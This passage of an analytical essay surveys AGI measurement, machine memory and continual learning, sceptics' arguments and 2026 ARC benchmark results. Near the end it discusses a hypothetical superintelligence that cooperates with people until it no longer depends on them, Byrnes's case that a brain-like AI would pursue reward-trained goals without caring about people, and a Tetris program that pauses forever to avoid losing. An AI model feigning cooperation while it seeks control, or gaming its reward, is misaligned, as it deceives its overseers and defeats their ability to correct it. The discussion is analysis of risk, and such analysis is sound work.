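
A single zero would make the whole product zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with, in effect, a millionth of full marks. No test could show which replacement value is right, yet GPT-5's score of 16 depends on it. The score would be about 8 with a billionth and about 31 with a thousandth.

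The measure also seems too harsh. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score about 38 overall, although many people would find it more useful than an ordinary colleague if somebody kept notes for it.

Fourati also simulates raising GPT-5's mark for memory storage from 0 to 30, and takes the large rise in the score as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities bring disproportionate gains. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. But any formula in which a zero lowers the score this much will produce a large rise when the zero is removed, so the simulation is not evidence that a slightly better memory would make GPT-5 much more capable. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a set of hard abstract puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version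 of the model. This comparison is weak support too, because percentages from unrelated tests have no common scale, and GPT-5 got 100% on mathematics.

Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten marks alongside the total. That seems right, because the ten marks show that GPT-5 was weakest at memory storage, and nobody has to choose a value of *p* to see it.

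These scores are also getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied his formula to four other 2025 models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But he used 17 published benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so his results cannot be compared with GPT-5's 57%.

### Four kinds of machine memory

It may seem strange that memory should be the weakest point of a computer program. Bostrom listed storage among the advantages of digital machines, and GPT-5 got 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. But people use "memory" for several different things:

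| Kind of memory | How information gets in | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Training on enormous amounts of text | Until the developer changes the weights | Stays fixed during use, and the model may recall it wrongly |
| Context window | The user or a program supplies text | Until the session ends | Expensive to fill, and too much text can swamp the model |
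| Stored notes | Software saves text and searches it later | As long as someone keeps the file | Helps only if someone wrote down the right thing and the search finds it |
| Lasting learning | Experience changes the learner | Often years, in people | Models in public use have very little of it |

Machines are far ahead of people on the first two. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 25 novels at once. Nobody can hold that much text in mind word for word. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that relying on such large inputs becomes costly and fails to scale for work that builds on days or weeks of earlier experience.

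Stored notes can hold much more. In the usual method, software divides documents into passages and gives each a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It gives each question a list of numbers too, then copies the passages with the closest numbers into the context window. Transformer compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

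Whether notes should count as memory is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and searchable databases "capability contortions", meaning they use one ability to cover for the lack of another. But by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude could save information from chats in a database and look it up later, and a product like that could probably recall an address from earlier in the day. Burnell and colleagues would count this as a success, because they recommend judging how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They also separate memory from learning, so a system fails at memory only if it loses a fact it had already taken in, and never taking in the fact is a failure to learn.

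On that view, a model with a good database may have a decent memory and still be a poor learner. This seems the more useful description, because facts are much easier to write down than skills. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt and sending her away at the first mistake. The teacher then writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions get.

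Notes can also leave out crucial information. Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary of their earlier session left out the reason for it. In 2026, researchers were still looking for good ways to test agents' notes. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) examines how the amount of stored information affects an agent's ability to use it.

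### Why a model can't just keep training

The obvious remedy would be to keep adjusting the model's weights while people use it. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new ruins what it could already do. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

An artificial example with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how it happens. Suppose the network computes

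output = *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input)

A simple network multiplies its two inputs by the weights *a* and *b* and adds the results. It has learned an old task in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 10, and both weights are 5. In a new task, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 2, but the network gives 5. Training on the new task lowers *a* to 2 but doesn't change *b*, because the second input is 0 and *b* didn't contribute to the error. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 10 to 7.

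The network could have done both tasks with weights of 2 and 8. It lost the old skill because nothing in the new task pushed *b* towards 8. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them serve thousands of purposes at once.

One remedy is to mix old training data with the new. In the example, training on both tasks together would lead to 2 and 8. Developers do this to update a model without starting from scratch, but they have to keep a large stock of old data and retrain on some of it each time.

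Another approach is to leave the original weights alone and add a small correction, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A square grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers. Instead of changing them all, developers train two thin grids, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000, and multiply them to get a full-sized correction. That takes only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA works well for modest changes, such as teaching a model a company's house style. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a correction might serve as a long-term memory if it kept updating as the model worked.

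The brain seems to avoid the problem by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes more slowly. Google researchers have tried similar arrangements. Their Titans design, published in December 2024, keeps the main network fixed while a small memory network beside it changes its weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, describes networks in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model they built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks.

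But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimated that Google's best model had around a trillion. The benchmarks also did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted that his results were enough to achieve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

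Liu's other objection seems more important. Even a model that never forgot anything would have to select what to learn. People choose and organize the data for today's models, whereas a new employee has to work out which experiences matter and what problem they relate to. A model should also ignore some experiences. If every conversation changed a public model's weights, malicious users could easily train it to be racist.

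Researchers disagreed about how long this would take. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute thought no special solution was needed, because larger versions of existing systems would become indistinguishable from human learners. At the start of 2026, though, companies still froze a leading model's weights before releasing it, and relied on long context windows, notes and small corrections like LoRA.

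### Patel and Sutskever on learning from experience

Patel doubted that AI would transform the economy within a few years, mainly because models lacked continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast, with tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. He would have accepted that from a new employee, who would improve. When a model wrote an essay with him, it sometimes picked up his taste after four paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended.

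Patel gives another example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and every job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to set up a training programme for each task.

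Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that ordinary extra training would probably have fixed Patel's podcast problems, and that models often failed at other work for different reasons, such as getting confused. He thought machine and human learning differed only in degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could in principle work the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he said they were improving at both.

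Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the difference is more fundamental. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

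Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and those are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better method of learning, and that their example proves such a method is possible. The argument shows that we aren't born with programming skills, but not that the method is simple, because evolution may have spent a very long time perfecting a general ability to learn. Sutskever also mentions that neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make the method harder to copy.

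He expects that in 5 to 20 years there will be a machine that learns as well as a person. In June, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Neither found this very reassuring. Sutskever describes superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel adds that the machine could learn both jobs at once. Copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and combine what they learned. The result might "functionally become a superintelligence" without further improvement in its design. In December he wrote that many people underestimate how big a deal real AGI will be because they picture it as more of today's AI.

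In June he had also said that his forecasts were very uncertain, so it still made a lot of sense to prepare for a hostile superintelligence in 2028. He held this view even though he thought models lacked the ability that mattered most for ordinary jobs and expected them to go without it for about seven years.

A rough comparison of computing power suggests that good learning would matter a great deal. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth, to train a single model. If a machine could learn as much from each calculation as a person does, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. But he notes that learning this well from little experience might take far more computing than the brain uses, in which case the change would be slower.

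The two sides also disagree about which would come first, a good learner or an automated AI researcher. One *AI 2027* writer, whose scenario depicts rapid progress, replied to Patel that AI would first become superhuman at programming, which would speed up research so much that innovations due in 2032 would arrive in 2028. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a machine without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. That seems too strong. AlphaGo Zero overtook the best human players despite learning inefficiently, and some AI research resembles Go in that a program can train a small network, measure the result and try again. Patel's doubt is more plausible when it comes to choosing which experiments are worth running, which is less like Go.

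### What merging would take

Patel's argument is powerful even if merging works badly, because there are so many copies. Suppose a model learns as well as a person, and 10,000 copies of it work ordinary hours, ten in each of 1,000 occupations. In one year they gain ten working years of experience in every occupation. If merging loses 90% of that experience, the merged model still gains a year's experience in each occupation every year.

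But what the copies learn has to be merged somehow. Hinton's averaging of weight changes works in training because the copies stay almost identical, which they wouldn't after a year in different jobs. Patel relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do their jobs and periodically send what they had learned to a central "hive mind", which would learn from all of them in batches. The specialists' weights could then differ by any amount. But the central model would still have to absorb lessons from a thousand occupations without any of them damaging the others, so catastrophic forgetting remains a problem.

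The lessons would also have to be good. An agent that misread a careless manager's praise, or picked up a bad habit that happened to work in one office, could pass the mistake on to every copy. Employers would also have to agree to share what their agents learned. A law firm might use an AI that had learned from other law firms, but it would not want its own clients' information to end up in a model its rivals also used. The system would need to separate general skill from private information, which even people sometimes find difficult.

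If all of this worked, the merged model would have enormous breadth. Whether it would also be superintelligent depends on how much an expert gains from further experience. The gain might be large in medicine, as Hinton's example of the family doctor suggests, but very small in a trade that people master in two years. The model might also gain from combining knowledge of fields that no one person has mastered together, though how much is unknown.

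When Patel put the argument to Sutskever, Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but thought its speed was hard to predict. He expected several companies to build such learners at around the same time and then specialise, since a company that had spent heavily on becoming excellent at litigation would be expensive to catch. Patel replied that a true human-like learner could learn litigation too. By December, Patel also doubted that the first company to make progress would get far ahead of its rivals. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages, with rivals copying each one, and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level.

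Patel takes some comfort from this, since a flawed early version would give people plenty of notice. But companies mostly check a model's safety before they release it, assuming it won't change afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after its release, those tests may no longer be valid. Even a poor early version of continual learning would have this problem.

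## Why sceptics in 2025 and 2026 expected no general intelligence soon

Patel and Sutskever thought language models lacked a crucial ability and still took superintelligence seriously. Other critics found the models' shortcomings more reassuring. Arguments on this subject often run together three claims:

1. Language models will never reach general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is far off by any route.
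3. Superintelligence is not worth worrying about now.

None of these claims implies another. Language models could fail to lead to general intelligence while some other design is close to achieving it. General intelligence could be decades away and still take decades to prepare for, which was Russell's answer to people who said it was too early to worry.

The table lists five positions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, and Steven Byrnes is a physicist who became an AI safety researcher.

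| Critic | Language models won't get there | Far off by any route | Not worth worrying about now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Not necessarily, and he is trying another route himself | Mostly yes |
| Gary Marcus | Yes, if developers only make them larger | Not soon, though he thinks a mixed design could work | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not central to their case | They expect effects over decades and reject AGI as a milestone | Yes, as a basis for drastic policy |
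| Cal Newport | Yes | Yes, if it is possible at all | Yes, though he thinks the pursuit of it does harm |
| Steven Byrnes | Yes | No, probably 5 to 25 years | No |

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes Marcus's line that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI". That is therefore only the first claim. People who cite him as a reason to relax use his premise to support a conclusion he rejects.

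### LeCun's case for a different design

According to The Decoder, LeCun argued in a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, that language models lack a world model. A world model lets a system predict what will happen next in its surroundings, including the results of its own actions.

Language models can give a probability to every possible next word because their vocabulary is fixed. LeCun says this can't work for video, because practically infinitely many things might happen next. The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about seven million digits. But the number of possible pages of text is also astronomical. Language models handle this by predicting one small piece at a time, and a program can do the same with an image. LeCun's better argument is that predicting every pixel wastes effort. In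 a film of a street, the leaves move unpredictably, and a system trained to predict each leaf may learn very little about whether a car is going to turn.

His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), ignores most of this detail:

1. A network turns the current scene into a list of numbers that represents its main features.
2. It does the same for the scene a moment later.
3. Another network tries to predict the later list from the earlier one.
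4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction more accurate. An extra rule stops the first network from giving every scene the same list, which would make prediction easy and useless.

A machine with a good model of this kind could plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

LeCun also compares a language model with a child. A model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. By the age of four, a child has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes, about 10¹⁴ bytes. The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, but two megabytes a second fits LeCun's total better, since the higher rate would produce about 10¹⁵ bytes over 16,000 waking hours. Children learn within months that objects fall and that hidden things still exist, but LeCun noted that no robot could yet clear a dinner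 table or fill a dishwasher.

If the child and the model receive equal amounts of data, the difference between them must arise because visual data is better for learning about the world or because the child is a better learner. LeCun's argument depends partly on the first explanation, but blind children also learn that objects fall and persist, and they grow up as intelligent as anyone else. They can touch things and move around, so the comparison between child and model still supports his view that acting in the world is valuable. It is weaker evidence that a system needs anything like a child's experience to do mathematics or write software.

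Brown replied that current models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule produced complicated creatures, and saw no sign that progress was levelling off. However, continued progress in mathematics would not show that a model could learn to run a kitchen.

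LeCun gave two reasons for thinking that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. One was that language models can't really plan, so they are not an existential threat at present. The other was that developers could give smarter systems fixed goals and guardrails that rule out certain actions. LeCun himself wants to build machines that plan, and he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company for this purpose. If he succeeded, the first reason would no longer apply, and his optimism would depend entirely on the second.

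### Whether errors compound

LeCun's most quoted technical argument is that a language model's mistakes accumulate. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides in which he presented it. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces each piece of text from the pieces before it, including its own mistakes. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, then the probability that an answer of *n* steps is entirely right is

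(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

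The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic for an agent. A programmer who makes a mistake on one line in a hundred can still write a working program of 1,000 lines, because running it reveals many of the mistakes, and an agent can run its program too. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system that has gone off track returns with probability *r* at each step. In the long run, the system is on track a fraction *r*/(*e* + *r*) of the time. If *e*, the chance of an error at each step, is 1% and *r* is 10%, that is 91%, however long the task.

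In real work, some errors are permanent. An agent can't unsend an email, and it may never notice a false assumption it made at the start. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and immediately repairs nine in ten of those errors, but the rest are fatal. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, so it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the agent can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate as it could without repairs. Checking therefore helps most on tasks where the work can be verified.

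Even if all three assumptions were true, the formula would not set a limit on what language models can do. A model would succeed half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*e* steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. The formula implies that no model will be perfect at every length, which is also true of people. Whether language models are "doomed" depends on how fast *e* falls and how many errors they can repair. Agents have been completing longer tasks, which suggests that at least one of these has been improving.

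### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism depends much less on how language models work. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal". They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

They distinguish the stages by which a technology has its effects. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, which means turning a method into a product. Diffusion follows as people adopt the product and change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors, for instance, gained little until they redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took decades.

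Safety can also limit how quickly AI is adopted. Americans have roughly one fatal road crash for every 100 million miles they drive. A company whose driverless cars cover 10 million miles a year would need ten years to drive the distance in which human drivers average one such crash, and longer to show that its cars were safer. Better software might reduce crashes, but the company would still need to drive the miles to prove it. Hospitals and power stations have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly.

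Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have about the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, AI is another tool that makes people more powerful, so an AI system should be compared with people who are using AI. That comparison favours people more than one with unaided humans would.

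However, that comparison may not always favour people. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs then improved until the person added almost nothing. Chess is a closed game, and people may keep an advantage for longer where success depends on relationships or legal authority. But chess shows that better tools don't guarantee people will remain useful.

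The strongest reply to the argument from diffusion is that some consequences don't require diffusion. Scientists split uranium in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The bomb changed world politics when only one country had it, even though nuclear power has never supplied most of the world's electricity. An AI company can likewise use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, without waiting for other industries to adopt it. If that research led to superintelligence, the slow adoption of earlier models would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that experiments and manufacturing would also slow the research, but the history of electricity is weak evidence for bottlenecks inside a laboratory.

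*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects that gradual effects don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones, which is a fair point. The reply asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any previous technology, which is a rather vague question.

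In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone, writing in their article's subtitle that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". In November they published a joint article with some of the *AI 2027* writers, agreeing that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came in the near future. So the two camps disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI was likely to come that soon.

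They advise policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a good objection to measures such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power whether or not superintelligence arrived. It applies poorly to research on controlling more capable systems, which would do little harm if the danger never came. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument is compatible with laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

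### What 76% of the survey's respondents rejected

Sceptics could also cite a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had sent out Etzioni's question in 2016. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

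The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of a smaller, self-selected group.

The question was about "current AI approaches", which could include methods other than language models. It left out approaches that nobody had yet developed, so it was narrower than whether AGI was near. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps named by the panel behind the report, which are long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

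As in Etzioni's survey, respondents who doubted scaling could also have seen a fairly large chance that it would work, since someone who gave it a 20% chance of producing AGI would have counted among the 76%. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, so people who doubted scaling could still care about safety.

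The panel's members included both Etzioni and Russell, and the report's chapter on ethics and safety quotes Turing's expectation that machines would take control. According to the chapter, AI researchers had learned not to speculate about the future after earlier periods of overpromising, so philosophers such as Bostrom took over the subject. By 2025, some of what those philosophers had discussed was no longer futuristic.

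According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines in 2025 gave way in early 2026, when many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and has long been worried about AI. In a later episode, it discussed the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also AI's continuing difficulty in running a business, and gave four reasons why long timelines were still possible.

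These forecasts can't be compared directly with the AAAI's 76%, because they came from different people answering different questions. But if expert opinion can move this far in about a year, it is a poor basis for confidence in either direction. The AAAI survey is a useful record of what many researchers thought in early 2025, before most of the models discussed in 2026 existed.

### From "no idea how to build it" to "no present concern"

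On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that AI of the kind they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied the next day that superintelligence was a fairy tale. He wrote that people have no idea how to create such machines and don't know whether they are possible. If they are, he thought, researchers are "many, many key technical innovations away". He dismissed the idea that language models would produce those innovations by programming better versions of themselves, calling it an old trope that lets people avoid the technical details.

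He was right to ask for details, because a company that says its model will invent whatever is missing has not explained how. But his own argument also has a gap. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, nobody can say whether it needs many more innovations or just one.

People can sometimes tell that a goal is distant without knowing how to reach it. Nobody knows how to send a person to another star, but physicists can calculate the energy required and see that no existing engine comes close to supplying it. No similar calculation exists for superintelligence. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and nothing in physics suggests that level is the limit.

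Understanding how a system would work matters less when developers train it than when they program it by hand. Nobody at DeepMind could have written down how to play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero did. But its training needed a clear measure of success, which nobody has for general intelligence. Not knowing how a superintelligence would work is therefore some reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't rule out one arriving sooner than expected.

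Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, tries to put a number on the delay. It grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the network design of 2017 behind modern language models. It then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. One version gives the probability of a breakthrough within the next *t* years as

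*t* / (*a* + *t*)

Nine years had passed since the 2017 breakthrough, so the chance of another like it would be 25% within three years and 50% within nine. If AGI needed a breakthrough as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance of one would reach 25% in a little over five years.

This method is very rough. The result depends on which past discovery one picks, and starting from the neural networks of the 1950s would put the 25% mark more than twenty years away. A breakthrough of the right size might also not produce AGI. And if two independent breakthroughs were necessary, each with a 25% chance within three years, the chance of both in that time would be only about 6%. But even if the estimate is inaccurate, someone who says that a new paradigm is necessary still has to explain why it will take a long time, when more researchers and computing power are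 available than before any earlier breakthrough.

Even if superintelligence is far off, ignoring it now makes sense only if useful preparation can wait, which Newport does not really argue. He does want intervention, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence has made OpenAI and Anthropic reckless and expects it to cause "cyber mayhem" if they carry on. He and the people he criticises might therefore support some of the same restrictions on those companies. They would disagree about research on controlling a superintelligence, which Newport would presumably consider a waste.

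Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) gives another reason to be calm: AI depends on people. They could cut off its electricity, cooling or chips, and an intelligent machine would see that destroying its own supply chain was self-defeating. This seems right about an open attack by a machine that has just become superintelligent. But a machine that wanted control would have a reason to cooperate until it no longer depended on people. People would also have to recognise the danger before they cut the power. The article accepts that the theoretical dangers of superintelligence are worth worrying about, but it considers incomplete systems with access to critical infrastructure a more urgent concern, and an expensive disappointment more likely than conquest by AI.

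A 2026 opinion piece on the South African technology site ITWeb warns that discussion of superintelligence distracts regulators from insecure products, surveillance and the power of large companies. It compares this with the panic about computers failing in the year 2000, which made a repairable fault look like an apocalypse. But the comparison supports the case for worrying early at least as much, because engineers avoided serious trouble by working on the fault for years before the deadline. The piece says that future risks "deserve investigation", so it mainly objects to how much attention they get and who sets the priorities.

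### Byrnes and the design that comes next

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong design, but he is more worried about superintelligence than most people who favour them. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) gives his probability of disaster as 90%. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that people can start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without outside help, whereas an AI of 2025 could do only parts of the job and needed people to keep it on course. He expects this to remain true of language models however much developers improve them. Yet the human brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in our genes, and people invented farming and space rockets with that same design, unmodified. He concludes that there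 is a fairly simple method of learning that researchers have not yet found.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same fact about unchanged brains to argue that power comes from accumulated technology. Both conclusions can be true. People needed knowledge built up over thousands of years to make a rocket, but they also needed brains that could accumulate that knowledge. A machine with the same ability could start by reading what people have already learned.

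Byrnes's forecasts about the new design are extreme. He guesses that training it to human level would take about 2 × 10²² calculations, a thousandth of what went into GPT-4. Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime was about fifteen times higher. Byrnes bases his guess on his own views about what the brain computes, and estimates of that vary enormously. If he is right, the computing power that Greenblatt expected companies to use on a single model could train 50,000 of these machines.

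He also thinks that once the new design did anything impressive, superintelligence would follow within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He reasons that language models get a head start by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would look useless for most of its development, but by the time it reached human level, it would already have a learning method that could take it further.

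One commenter argues that the change would be slower. Early versions of the new design would be inefficient, so a company would probably get impressive results on a huge cluster of chips long before anyone could on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the design with language models, which would make it useful sooner. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero's method needed about 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from the level of a skilled human to far above the best player. An increase that large would take years if developers were already using all the chips they could get. But if the new design first worked on a small machine, the data centres built for language models could supply 300 times as much computing power almost at once. The speed of the change therefore depends a good deal on how efficient the first working version is, which nobody knows.

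Byrnes says AGI will probably take 5 to 25 years, though he adds that nobody knows. He calls it "insane" to assume that either language models will reach AGI within a couple of years or the whole subject is hype. He argues that planning is urgent even if AGI is 25 years away.

Byrnes also thinks the next design would be harder to make safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models behave fairly decently because they learn mainly by imitating human writing, in which decent behaviour is common. In a partly invented example, he supposes that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before training to 0.1% after it has learned from text, and to 30% after further training by reward. Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in that increase. On this view, later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already picked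 up from people.

A brain-like system would act on whatever its rewards had taught it to want. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. Similarly, a machine could learn a great deal about what people want without caring whether they get it. Most people do care about others and about fitting in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that a machine would lack unless someone designed them.

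The argument makes the good behaviour of current models weaker evidence that their successors will behave well, if the successors learn differently. It also applies to language models to the extent that developers train them more by reward and less by imitation. But it relies on developers not finding a way to mix a lot of human imitation into the new design. The commenter thinks they would find one, because it would improve performance.

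Byrnes and LeCun largely agree in expecting a machine that models the world and plans towards goals its designers have built in. LeCun regards these goals as the safety measure. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write such goals in code, and cites a program that learned to pause Tetris for ever to avoid losing.

He thinks the problem needs work before the new design looks impressive, because there may be very little time afterwards. Rules for giant data centres would help only slightly if a small group with a few chips could build the machine. Campaigns aimed specifically at language models might even help the researchers who are trying to replace them. There may already be some evidence against his forecast about language models. He expected them to stay in the same class as ordinary programming tools, but the breakthrough in mathematics that 80,000 Hours discussed suggests that they can do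 more. If they do improve further than he expected, that would hardly be a reason to worry less.

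## How far the gap closed on measured tasks in 2026

Critics had said that language models could not pick up unfamiliar tasks the way people do, or work for long without supervision. Scores on tests of both abilities rose very quickly in 2026. AI companies also began publishing figures for their own everyday research, where agents did much worse.

### The ARC tests

Two years after arguing against an intelligence explosion, Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) test. He thought skill at any one task was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can train a system to have that skill with enough practice data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a skill it has not practised. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The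 solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers is little help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. Ordinary language models scored 0% on it at launch, and models that reason at length before answering scored in single digits. GPT-5 reached about 10% that August. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

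The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can finish all of them. To score a system on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needs to finish it by the number the system needs, then squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets (1/10)², or 1%.

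By the foundation's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September. A system would score about the same as Astra if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than a person.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with different software managing its context. A long game produces a long record of moves, and this software controls how much of that record stays in the model's context window. The foundation used OpenAI's context management for the 99.9% run and the same standard software as for other companies' models for the 62.7% run. Only the lower score is comparable with the other models' results, and the difference between Astra's two scores is not progress over time. But the higher score also counts if one tests whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.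 It suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games and lost points in the lower-scoring run mainly by losing track of what it had already tried.

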